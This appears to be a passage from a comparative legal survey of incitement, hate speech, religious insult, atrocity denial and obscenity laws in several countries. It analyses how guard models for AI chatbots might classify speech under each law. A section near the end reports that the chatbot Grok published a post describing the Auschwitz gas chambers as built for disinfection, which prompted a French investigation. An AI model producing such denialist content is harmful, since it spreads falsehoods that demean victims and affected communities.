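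The sedition offence disappeared in July 2024, when a new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, came into force. Section 152 covers much of the same ground:

1. A person acts purposely or knowingly.
2. The person uses words, signs, electronic communication, money or other means.
3. The act excites or attempts to excite secession, armed rebellion or subversive activities, encourages separatist feelings, or endangers India's sovereignty, unity and integrity.

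The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. An explanation attached to the section protects criticism of government measures that seeks to change them lawfully. The text doesn't mention violence or disorder, so the section's reach depends largely on whether courts carry over the limit from Kedar Nath Singh. In August 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear constitutional challenges to the section. The same month, the Himachal Pradesh High Court granted bail to a man accused of posting a slogan praising Pakistan, reasoning that praising another country without denouncing India does not excite rebellion or separatism.

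Section 152 protects the state, so a call for one community to attack another is more likely to fall under section 353, which punishes statements intended or likely to incite a class or community to commit offences against another.

China's offence of inciting subversion, in Article 105 of its Criminal Law, has only two elements:

1. A person incites others, by spreading rumours, by slander or by any other means.
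2. The incitement is to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

Article 105(2) of China's Criminal Law, which prohibits inciting subversion of state power, doesn't require violence, imminence or any likelihood of success, so a label based on the American definition of incitement would miss nearly all the speech it covers. The basic penalty is up to five years in prison, with more for ringleaders and serious cases. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years for six essays and his part in Charter 08, a manifesto for peaceful constitutional reform. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also prohibit services from generating content that incites subversion, so the category applies directly to a chatbot's answers.

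Japan is a useful contrast, because its test looks at how strongly the speech pushes its audience. The Subversive Activities Prevention Act of 1952 punishes incitement to insurrection and to certain other serious crimes. For arson or murder, for example, the elements are:

1. The speaker has a political purpose.
2. The speaker aims to have someone commit the crime.
3. The speech gives a stimulus strong enough to create or reinforce a listener's resolve to commit it.

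Japan's Supreme Court upheld the offence in 1990, in a case about speeches before a violent protest in Tokyo. It considered such incitement dangerous enough to fall outside constitutional protection and did not require imminence.

### Post B under each test

Post B says that a group will one day have to be dealt with by force. The example deliberately omits the group, speaker, audience and occasion. The verdicts below are interpretations of the law, and a court with all the facts could disagree with any of them.

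| Law | Reading of post B | Missing facts that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| US, incitement | Protected, since "one day" is not imminent | The speaker says it to an angry crowd outside the group's building and urges them to act now |
| US, true threats | Not a threat on these words alone | The speaker sends it to a member of the group, aware of the risk that it will frighten them |
| EU directive | Probably not an offence | It praises a recent attack, the speaker wants another, and the audience includes likely attackers |
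| Germany, section 111 | Probably not an offence, since it calls for no recognisable crime | It names an act, such as burning down a hostel |
| UK, section 1 | Uncertain, probably not an offence | A reasonable reader would take "force" to mean terrorism and the post as encouragement |
| European Court of Human Rights | Punishment would probably breach Article 10 | A prominent politician publishes it during a wave of killings |
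| India, sections 152 and 353 | Possible under 353; unlikely under 152 | The group is a religious community in a tense district (353), or the post supports armed secession (152) |
| China, Article 105 | Depends almost entirely on the group | The group is the Communist Party leadership, which would make an offence likely |
| Japan, 1952 act | Probably not an offence | The speaker has a political purpose and urges listeners to commit murder or arson |

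The group's identity matters most in China and India, while timing matters most in the United States. A guard model that receives only the text of post B can confidently determine at most the first of these verdicts.

### What each element adds

The imminence requirement protects more speech than any other element of the *Brandenburg* test. Its usual justification comes from Justice Brandeis, who argued in 1927 that the state should not silence bad speech if there is time to answer it with more speech. If the danger is not imminent, the police also have time to act. Without the requirement, a grave but remote danger can justify punishment. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld convictions of Communist Party leaders by weighing the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability. Suppose a speech has a 1% chance of contributing, ten years later, to an uprising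 that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, more than enough to justify punishment under the *Dennis* formula. *Brandenburg* protects the speech because an uprising ten years away is not imminent.

Imminence is the hardest element of incitement to apply to online text, because a post has no fixed audience and someone may read it a year after it is published. Very little of what a chatbot writes would therefore count as incitement in the United States.

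A likelihood requirement protects speakers whom nobody is likely to follow. The EU's "danger" requirement is weaker, since the danger can be distant. The UK act has neither requirement, so a post that no one acts on can still be criminal. An intent requirement protects a historian who quotes a call to arms and a novelist who invents one. A recklessness standard protects them less, because it also covers people who see the risk and publish anyway. The EU and UK offences require communication to the public, so a chatbot's private answer would generally fall outside them until the user posts it.

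Llama Guard 4's model card says its violent crimes category covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes. This is closer to the UK offence than to Brandenburg. It is broader than the UK offence because it isn't limited to terrorism and it includes text that endorses a past attack without suggesting that anyone should repeat it.

| Test | State of mind | What the speech must do | Imminence | Likelihood or danger |
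|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, incitement | Intent | Advocate force or lawbreaking | Required | Likely to produce the act |
| US, true threats | Recklessness | Convey that the speaker means to commit violence | Not required | Not required |
| EU directive | Intent | Advocate terrorism, directly or indirectly | Not required | Danger of an offence |
| Germany, section 111 | Intent | Call publicly for a recognisable crime | Not required | Not required |
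| UK, section 1 | Intent or recklessness | Encourage terrorism, directly or indirectly | Not required | Not required |
| European Court of Human Rights | One factor among several | No fixed rule; support for a violent group can be enough | Not required | Likely effect, judged in context |
| India, section 152 | Purpose or knowledge | Excite rebellion or secession, encourage separatist feelings, or endanger national unity | Not required | Unsettled; a tendency to disorder if Kedar Nath Singh applies |
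| India, section 353 | Intent, unless incitement is likely | Incite one community to commit offences against another | Not required | Likely incitement, unless intended |
| China, Article 105 | Intent | Incite subversion, with or without violence | Not required | Not required |
| Japan, 1952 act | Aim that the crime occur; political purpose for arson or murder | Incite a listed serious crime | Not required | Stimulus strong enough to affect a listener's resolve |

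## Hate speech, insults to religion and denial of atrocities

Whether speech is incitement to crime depends on what its audience may do next. Hate speech offences depend on how speech leads people to regard a group, and offences of religious insult or Holocaust denial can apply even if the speech changes no one's mind. The countries compared here disagree more about these offences than about incitement. They differ mainly in which groups the law protects, what conduct it punishes, whether the speech must endanger public order, and whether truth, art or scholarship is a defence.

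### Why the United States has no hate speech offence

In 1990 several teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, made a cross from broken chair legs and burned it in the yard of a Black family. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had narrowed the ordinance to "fighting words", abuse likely to provoke an immediate fight, which states can generally ban. The U.S. Supreme Court still struck it down in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), because it covered fighting words on only a few subjects and left abuse about someone's politics or union membership legal. Under the ruling, even when a government can ban a whole category of speech, it generally can't single out the messages it dislikes within that category.

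That reasoning rules out the usual hate speech law, which lists protected characteristics. Two later decisions show how far the protection extends. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of a small church picketed a marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers", and the marine's father won millions of dollars in damages. The Court threw out the award because the signs addressed matters of public concern and the picketers stood on public land. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), an Asian American rock band wanted to register its name, The Slants, which reclaims a slur. The Court held that a much milder measure, a rule against registering trademarks that disparage people, violated the First Amendment.

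Threats remain punishable. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court allowed states to ban cross burning meant to intimidate, that is, to make a person or group fear bodily harm or death. It rejected a clause that let jurors infer this intent from the burning alone, because a cross burned at a rally may not threaten anyone. States may also impose longer sentences on criminals who choose their victims by race.

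Zufall and colleagues conclude that US law cannot be the basis for a hate speech detector. They are right about a "hate" label, but a detector based on US law could still flag threats. The First Amendment binds only governments, so a US company may forbid hate speech in its own product.

### Stirring up hatred in Europe

The EU's minimum standard comes from *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), which is still in force. Article 1 sets out the offence of intentionally and publicly inciting violence or hatred against a group, but lets states punish only conduct that is either likely to disturb public order or threatening, abusive or insulting. According to Zufall and colleagues, only a few states have done so.

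Zufall and colleagues read the framework decision as excluding statements about "foreigners" or "refugees" in general, because those words don't identify a nationality or an ethnic group. On their reading, a hateful post can fall within the EU minimum if it refers to Syrians, but not if it refers only to refugees.

In Germany both posts could be criminal. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code has three elements:

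1. The speech is capable of disturbing the public peace. (No disturbance has to happen.)
2. Its target is a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person who belongs to one of these.
3. It incites hatred, calls for violent or arbitrary measures, or attacks human dignity by insulting, maliciously disparaging or defaming the target.

The penalty is three months to five years in prison. Germany's Constitutional Court has limited the offence. In 2010 it set aside the convictions of far-right activists over posters calling for the repatriation of foreigners, because the lower courts had not shown an attack on anyone's human dignity. Demanding that a group leave the country is not enough by itself for a conviction, and much depends on what else the speaker says about the group.

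In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 sets different rules for race and religion. For racial hatred, the words must be threatening, abusive or insulting, and it is enough that they are likely to stir up hatred. For hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. The act expressly protects ridicule, insult and abuse of religions. English courts treat Jews and Sikhs as racial groups, so the stricter race rule covers speech about them but not about Christians or Muslims.

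For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three people with training in law or criminology which of 100 hateful tweets about women and immigrants could be prosecuted under Greek, Italian and UK law. All three agreed on only four prosecutable tweets under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under UK law. The sample is small and the three often disagreed, but most of the tweets were probably not crimes in any of the three countries.

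Some of the differences came from which groups each law protects. The Italian statute doesn't mention gender, so most of the tweets about women fell outside it. Korre and colleagues suggest that such tweets might be punishable in the UK, but a prosecutor in England would need to use another offence because the stirring-up offences there don't cover sex. One tweet demanded mass deportation and had a hashtag about building a wall. Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive in it, while the third connected it to the US–Mexico border and considered it prosecutable.

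French courts may soon consider a similar statement. Euronews' *Des Bataclan à l'envers* reported in November 2026 that the novelist Michel Houellebecq faces formal investigation over remarks about Muslims in a 2022 magazine interview. He had said that native French people wanted Muslims to stop robbing and attacking them, or else leave. French judges open a formal investigation almost automatically in press cases, so this step is little indication of how the case will end.

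The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted that people can be punished for failing to remove hate speech that others posted online. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), a local politician did not remove other users' comments about Muslims from his public Facebook page for about six weeks during an election campaign. French courts fined him, and the European Court held by 13 votes to four that this did not violate his freedom of expression. The ruling depended partly on his role as a politician and doesn't directly apply to a company that runs a chatbot.

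### Stirring up hatred in Asia

India's main offence, section 196 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, largely repeats a colonial provision. It punishes promoting enmity, hatred or ill will between groups on grounds of religion, race, place of birth, residence, language, caste, community "or any other ground whatsoever". This open-ended list makes section 196 broader than any European law discussed here. The usual maximum sentence is three years in prison.

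India's Supreme Court has narrowed this offence, holding that the older provision required an intention to cause disorder or incite violence. In *Imran Pratapgarhi v. State of Gujarat* (2025), it quashed a police case, brought partly under section 196, against an opposition politician who had posted a video with a poem. The Court held that judges must assess words by their effect on reasonable, strong-minded people, not on those who see hostility in every criticism. The police had registered the case despite the earlier narrowing, and a person can spend months or years under investigation before a court ends it.

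Singapore punishes people who deliberately wound others' racial or religious feelings or knowingly promote enmity between groups. To prevent such speech, the government can also issue restraining orders under the Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act 1990 that stop a person from speaking publicly on a subject. Parliament extended this approach to race in February 2025, when it passed the Maintenance of Racial Harmony Act. That act, which applies from dates the minister sets, gathers the racial offences into one statute. It also lets the authorities offer some offenders a chance to make amends with the community they insulted, which may spare them prosecution. A guard model can't represent a restraining order in a category definition, because the order makes it illegal for one named person to say what anyone else may lawfully say.

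Indonesia's new Criminal Code came into force in January 2026. Article 242 punishes public expressions of hostility, hatred or contempt towards groups defined by race, nationality, ethnicity, colour, sex or disability. Article 300 covers religion and belief, and punishes public expressions of hatred or hostility as well as incitement to violence or discrimination. Both offences carry up to three years in prison. Neither requires that the speech influence an audience, so publicly voicing contempt for an ethnic group can be a crime in itself. The German and EU offences, by contrast, require incitement or an attack on dignity.

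Article 249 of China's Criminal Law punishes serious cases of inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination with up to three years in prison, and especially serious cases with up to ten. Courts have applied it to criticism of the government. In 2015 a Beijing court gave the human rights lawyer Pu Zhiqiang a suspended three-year sentence for this offence and for "picking quarrels", based on seven microblog posts, some of which criticised official policy in Xinjiang. A guard model trained on Chinese convictions could therefore learn to flag posts that defend a minority as hatred.

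Japan has a national hate speech law without penalties. The 2016 act declares unfair discriminatory speech against people of foreign origin who live lawfully in Japan to be unacceptable, and national and local governments are expected to work against it through education and advice. Since July 2020, an ordinance in Kawasaki, a city with a large Korean community, has allowed fines of up to 500,000 yen for hate speech in streets, parks and other public places. The city must first issue a recommendation and then an order, so only a third violation leads to a fine. The penalty doesn't cover online posts.

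### Insults to religion

The hate speech offences above protect believers, but a law can also protect the beliefs themselves. The history of India's section 299 illustrates the difference. In the 1920s a publisher in Lahore issued a pamphlet that mocked the private life of Muhammad. A court acquitted him in 1927 because the existing offence concerned enmity between living communities, and the judge did not think it covered satire of a dead religious leader. The colonial legislature created a new offence the same year to cover such insults, and section 299 now reproduces it. It punishes anyone who insults the religion or religious beliefs of a class of citizens with the deliberate and malicious intention of outraging their feelings. India's Supreme Court upheld the offence in *Ramji Lal Modi v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1957), explaining that it does not cover careless or unintended insults.

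Singapore has a similar rule about wounding religious feelings. In 2016 a court jailed Amos Yee, a teenage blogger, for six weeks over posts about Islam and Christianity. In 2017 an Indonesian court sentenced Jakarta's Christian governor to two years in prison under the old criminal code for telling voters that opponents were using a verse of the Quran to deceive them. Article 300 of the new code no longer mentions blasphemy, and its official explanation exempts objective or scholarly discussion that avoids hostile wording. But the article still protects religions as well as their followers, so a similar prosecution remains possible.

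Europe has no common rule on insults to religion. England and Wales abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008. Section 166 of the German Criminal Code still punishes people who revile a religion in a way that could disturb the public peace, though prosecutors rarely use it. Austria fined a woman 480 euros for suggesting at a political seminar that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the fine, reasoning that her statements lacked a sufficient factual basis and could arouse justified indignation among Muslims.

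Four years later, in *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a pop singer whom Poland had fined for saying that the Bible's authors had been drinking wine and smoking herbs. The judges found that her words didn't amount to improper or abusive attacks that incited hatred or disturbed religious peace. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, but they differ partly because the Austrian courts had examined the context in detail and the Polish courts had not. Someone labelling a joke about a prophet cannot know how carefully a future court will write its judgment.

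### Denial of atrocities

The framework decision also requires EU states to punish people who publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but only if they do so in a way likely to incite violence or hatred against a group. A 2014 report summarised by EUR-Lex found that a number of states had not fully or correctly adopted the denial offences.

German law goes further on Nazi crimes. Section 130(3) punishes anyone who publicly approves, denies or plays down an act of genocide committed under Nazi rule, in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace. The maximum is five years in prison. The Constitutional Court held in 2018 that denial by itself indicates a danger to the public peace. In a companion decision it set aside a conviction for playing down Nazi crimes, because the lower courts had not separately established that danger. Truth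 can't be a defence to denial, since German courts treat the Holocaust as an established fact that needs no proof. The law exempts art, scholarship, teaching and reporting, so a historian may quote a denier.

France can punish the denial of atrocities even when it poses no risk to public order. Article 24 bis of the 1881 press law, quoted in the French Constitutional Court's *Decision no. 2015-512 QPC* (2016), punishes people who contest the existence of crimes against humanity as the Nuremberg charter defined them. They face up to a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. The court upheld the article. Since 2017, a second paragraph of the article has covered other atrocities for which a French or international court has convicted someone.

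The European Court of Human Rights treats Holocaust denial differently from denial of other atrocities. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), it rejected a complaint from a French philosopher who had disputed the Holocaust in a book. It relied on Article 17 of the European Convention, which prevents people from using its rights to destroy the rights of others. It held that denying clearly established historical facts was not historical research.

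In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to seven that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide "an international lie" at public events in the country. His speeches didn't call for hatred of Armenians, and there was no great tension in Switzerland at the time. The court explained that judges in countries with direct experience of Nazi crimes can presume that Holocaust denial incites hatred, but for other atrocities a state has to show this from the context. A guard model that applies one "atrocity denial" rule everywhere would not reflect this distinction.

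### Grok and the French denial law

In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published a post in French on Musk's social network X that led to an investigation under the French denial law. Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post described the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau as "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and suited to that purpose rather than to mass executions. Scottish Legal News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial* adds that Grok appeared to verify claims by a French neo-Nazi previously convicted of Holocaust denial. The post stayed online for three days and drew more than a million views. Later Grok posts acknowledged the error and pointed to evidence of the killings, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk,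 X*.

The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an investigation of X that it had opened in January 2025 over the platform's algorithm. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), officers searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and prosecutors invited Musk and the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to interviews on April 20. Neither attended, and X called the allegations "baseless".

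On May 6 the Paris prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges. Its statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine suspected offences. Most concern child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes or data, and the last is contesting a crime against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if they failed to appear, a warrant would have the same effect. In late August the head of the office's cybercrime section was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). No court had yet ruled on the Grok post.

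The word "facilitated" leaves open the hardest legal question, which is who contested the crime. The candidates include the user who prompted Grok, the platform that published the answer and the company that built the model. A prosecutor would normally also have to prove intent, which is hard when no person wrote the sentence.

The post would also be difficult for many guard models. The reported sentence contains no slur or threat and doesn't mention Jews, so a guard whose hate category looks for hostile language about a group could easily let it through. Catching it requires a rule about denial and enough historical knowledge to recognise a claim about ventilation systems as a standard denialist argument.

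### The laws compared

| Law | Protected groups | Punished conduct | Risk to public order | Truth, art or scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None specifically | Threats and intimidation, whoever the target | Not relevant to threats | No hate speech offence to defend against |
| EU framework decision | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Inciting hatred or violence; some denial | Optional for states | No listed defence, but free expression limits the offence |
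| Germany, section 130 | The same kinds of group, plus sections of the population | Inciting hatred; attacks on dignity; denial of Nazi genocide | Speech must be capable of disturbing the peace | Exemption for art, scholarship and reporting covers denial |
| England and Wales | Race, religion, sexual orientation | Stirring up hatred; for religion, only by threatening words | Not required | Explicit protection for criticism and ridicule of religion |
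| India, sections 196 and 299 | Open list, including caste and language | Promoting enmity; malicious insult to religion | Courts look for a tendency to disorder | No listed defence; intent requirement spares good-faith work |
| Japan, 2016 act | People of foreign origin living lawfully in Japan | Nothing nationally; repeated street hate speech in Kawasaki | Not required | No listed defence |
| Singapore | Race and religion | Promoting enmity; wounding feelings | Required for some offences | No general defence of truth |
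| Indonesia, Articles 242 and 300 | Race, ethnicity, religion, sex, disability and others | Expressing hatred or hostility | Not required | Exemption for objective or scholarly discussion of religion |
| China, Article 249 | Ethnic groups | Inciting hatred or discrimination | "Serious circumstances" | No listed defence |

Three of the specimen posts fall within this area. Post A says all members of a religion are criminals who should be expelled, post C denies the Holocaust, and post E mocks a religion's founder. The verdicts assume that an adult posted each one publicly in a country with no current riots. A court could disagree with some of the verdicts.

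| System | Post A | Post C | Post E |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| EU framework decision | Probably an offence, if the author intends to incite hatred | An offence only if likely to incite hatred or violence | Outside the decision |
| Germany | Probably an offence | An offence | Lawful unless it reviles the religion and could disturb the peace |
| England and Wales | Not stirring up religious hatred, since it isn't threatening; possibly racial hatred if the group is Jews or Sikhs | No specific offence, but a grossly offensive post can break communications law | Lawful |
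| European Court of Human Rights | A state may punish it | A state may punish it | A state may punish it in some contexts |
| India | Probably an offence under section 196 | No specific offence | An offence under section 299 if deliberate and malicious |
| Japan | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Singapore | Probably an offence | No specific offence | Probably an offence if meant to wound |
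| Indonesia | Probably an offence | No specific offence | Possible, if the mockery expresses hatred or hostility |
| China | Possible, if the religion stands for an ethnic group | No specific offence | Possible on the same condition |

Outside the United States and Japan, the legal systems come closest to agreeing on post A. German case law suggests that the word "criminals" matters more than the demand for expulsion. Annotators for Zufall and colleagues marked as punishable a very similar tweet, which called all Muslims rapists and urged readers to protect German women. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted punishment for milder speech. In *Norwood v. United Kingdom* (2004), it rejected a complaint from a British man convicted for displaying a poster with the words "Islam out of Britain" and a picture of the burning Twin Towers. His conviction was for a public order offence about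 causing alarm or distress, so post A may still be punishable in England despite the table's verdict on stirring up hatred.

No single level of strictness would fit both German and Indian law. Germany punishes post C but usually not post E, while India punishes post E if the insult is malicious and has no specific rule for post C.

### Arguments for and against

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the best-known case for hate speech laws in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He argues that members of vulnerable groups need a public assurance that others accept them as equals, so that they can go to work or school without expecting hostility. Hateful leaflets and posters undermine this assurance. Like pollution, each one does little damage, but together they signal to a minority that it isn't welcome and to other bigots that they have company. Waldron calls this equal standing dignity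 and distinguishes it from hurt feelings. On his view the law should protect Muslims' standing as citizens but not shield Islam from attack, so it could punish post A but not post E.

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that hate speech laws weaken the legitimacy of other laws. He argued that a majority may fairly force a racist employer to obey an anti-discrimination law only if the employer had a chance to speak against it. Waldron replied that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a narrow hate speech law leaves people free to oppose anti-discrimination laws in less abusive language. This answer works fairly well for section 130 as German courts apply it, but badly for laws that punish any expression of contempt.

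In *HATE: Why We Should Resist It with Free Speech, Not Censorship* (2018), Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that words like "hatred" and "insult" give officials too much discretion, which they often use against dissidents and minorities. She prefers counter-speech, meaning rebuttal, education and support for the people attacked. She also points out that Weimar Germany prosecuted Nazis for antisemitic speech without stopping their rise.

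Defenders of the laws reply that counter-speech puts the burden on the people under attack, who may be too frightened to answer or have far fewer listeners than their attackers. Weimar is also weak evidence against the laws, since a law can fail to prevent a catastrophe and still do some good. But cases in Asia strongly support Strossen's worry about discretion. Pu Zhiqiang, who defended minorities, was sentenced for inciting ethnic hatred, and Jakarta's governor belonged to a religious minority himself.

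The governments of India and Singapore also argue that insults to religion can start riots. The fear is reasonable, because both countries have had deadly communal violence. But a law based on the audience's reaction gives the most protection to whichever group is most likely to riot, so Post E would be lawful or criminal depending on whose founder it mocks.

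## Obscenity and sexual content

Obscenity laws traditionally protect a text's readers, or public morals in general, whereas hate speech laws protect the people it attacks. A court applying an obscenity law therefore has to decide whether to judge the text by the reaction of an average adult, a child, the local community or the judge. The countries compared here differ so much on this that an author could be imprisoned in China for a story sold openly in London. Most sexual content categories in guard models cover anything explicit, without specifying whose reaction counts.

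### United States

A Californian mail-order seller sent five unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant, and the manager complained to the police. The seller's conviction led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), under which a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

1. An average person, judging by the community's present standards, would find that the whole work appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
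2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The whole work has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors may apply the standards of their own community to the first two conditions. The Court considered the country too big and diverse for a single standard, and didn't think Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people tolerate in Las Vegas. The third condition doesn't vary by place. The Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that jurors must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work.

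The "average person" standard replaced a much stricter English rule from *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), which treated a text as obscene if it could corrupt the people most open to immoral influence. Under *Hicklin*, a court could find a whole novel obscene because a single passage might harm a schoolchild.

Critics of local standards argued that sellers would withhold material nationwide to avoid prosecution in the strictest town. The Court replied that a national standard would also suppress material in places that tolerate it. This was a fair answer for brochures, since a seller chooses where to mail them, but it works less well for web pages, which people can open anywhere. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a national standard should apply online. Justice Brennan, who had written several of the Court's earlier obscenity opinions, dissented because he no longer believed that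 any definition could separate obscene material from protected speech.

Words alone can be obscene in the United States, but prosecutors now very rarely charge anyone over written stories about adults.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 1996 federal ban on images that "appear to be" of minors having sex, including computer-generated ones. The Court reasoned that making such images harms no children and that the ban covered works of serious value (Walsh, 2002). The ruling has two limits that matter for image generators. Aronson (2002), in *The Supreme Court Strikes Down a “Virtual” Child Porn Law*, points out that nobody had challenged a separate ban on altering pictures of real children. Virtual images that are obscene under the Miller test also remain unprotected. In 2003, Congress passed a law against obscene images of minors that covers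 drawings and doesn't require that the child exist.

In American law, material can also be obscene for minors but protected for adults. Texas requires age checks on websites if at least a third of their content is "sexual material harmful to minors", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld this law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). In 2004 it had held that a federal law meant to protect minors online was probably unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the Court used a less demanding test this time, although it accepted that the Texas law burdens adults. The majority considered that burden incidental.

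EFF, a digital rights group, objects that age checks will keep adults from lawful speech, end their anonymity and put their data at risk. These drawbacks are real, but the ruling covers only sexual material that states may already keep from minors, and it doesn't let states ban that material for adults.

### Europe

The EU has no general obscenity offence, and the European Court of Human Rights leaves most of the subject to national authorities. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it accepted the conviction of a publisher over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a chapter on sex, although the book was on sale in several other European countries. The judges found no uniform European conception of morals and considered national authorities better placed to say what their own society requires. They accepted the conviction even though they declared in the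 same judgment that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

*Müller v. Switzerland* (1988) concerned three large paintings of sexual acts, some involving animals, at an exhibition in Fribourg. Swiss courts fined the artist and the organisers and confiscated the paintings. The European Court found no violation, partly because the exhibition was free and had no age limit. In *Akdaş v. Turkey* (2010), however, it ruled for a publisher whom Turkey had fined over a translation of an erotic novel by the French poet Guillaume Apollinaire. The Court held that a state's discretion did not extend to denying its public access to a work that belonged to Europe's literary heritage. Literary standing can therefore outweigh national moral standards, but a chatbot user can't show that a newly generated story has any literary standing.

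In England and Wales, the Obscene Publications Act 1959 applies to anything that tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. The act modified the Hicklin test by requiring courts to consider the whole work and its likely audience, and it added a defence for works of literary, artistic or scientific merit. Penguin used this defence successfully at its 1960 trial over D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Since 2019, prosecutors' guidance has advised against charges over material that shows lawful, consensual acts between adults if the acts involve no serious harm and the likely audience is over 18. The act can still apply to text, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene messages to one person in an online chat counts as publication. A chatbot's private answer might therefore count too.

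A separate offence from 2008 punishes mere possession of extreme pornographic images, but doesn't cover text. The image must be pornographic, explicit and realistic. It must also be grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and show one of a list of acts, such as rape, life-threatening violence or sex with an animal. This definition is unusually precise for an obscenity law, and an annotator could turn most of it into yes-or-no questions.

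British regulators now concentrate on keeping lawful pornography from children. In September 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The Online Safety Act exempts text-only pornography from its age-check duty.

German pornography law mainly aims to protect minors. Section 184 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to give pornography to anyone under 18 or make it accessible to them. Adults may have it, and websites may provide it if they verify each user's age. Distributing pornography that shows violence or sexual acts with animals is an offence, even to adults. In 1990 the Constitutional Court held that a novel can be both pornography and art. The case concerned *Josefine Mutzenbacher*, the fictional memoir of a Viennese prostitute, and the court required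 the authorities to weigh artistic freedom against the protection of minors before restricting the book's sale.

### Asia

India's Supreme Court applied the Hicklin test in 1964, when it upheld a Bombay bookseller's conviction for selling *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Court abandoned the test in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014). A magazine and a newspaper had reprinted a photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker naked with his fiancée, which the couple had presented as a protest against racism. The Court held that judges must apply contemporary community standards and consider the picture's message, and it ended the prosecution.

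"Community standards" means something different in India than in the United States, because India has no jury trials for obscenity offences and the judge decides what the community thinks. Section 294 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita keeps the phrase "deprave and corrupt" from the colonial code. For online material, section 67A of the Information Technology Act sets a maximum of five years in prison for a first conviction for publishing material that shows sexually explicit acts, with an exception for works of literature, art or science.

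Japan's Article 175 punishes the distribution of obscene material without defining it. In 1957, when the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the Japanese translator and publisher of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, it defined obscene material as material that needlessly stimulates sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of shame and violates proper ideas of sexual morality. Judges apply what they take to be society's accepted ideas, and the Court said they should do so even if most people's moral sense had dulled. Miller takes nearly the opposite approach, treating the community's actual attitudes as a fact for jurors to determine.

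Japanese enforcement now focuses on uncensored genitals. The artist Megumi Igarashi, known as Rokudenashiko, made a kayak modelled on her own vulva and sent the 3D scan to people who had funded the project. Courts fined her 400,000 yen for distributing the scan, and the Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2020. The courts acquitted her over decorated plaster casts of her vulva because the decoration made them less realistic. In 2025 Tokyo police arrested four people for selling AI-generated posters of naked women, an offence that does not require a real model or a victim.

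In China, Article 367 of the Criminal Law defines obscene articles as those that depict sexual acts in concrete detail or openly promote lewdness. It exempts medical and scientific works and treats erotic passages in works of artistic value more leniently. Producing obscene articles for profit is punishable by up to life in prison in especially serious cases. In 2018 a court in Anhui province sentenced a novelist who wrote as Tianyi to ten and a half years in prison for an erotic novel about gay men that had sold about 7,000 copies. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI also prohibit services from generating obscene content.

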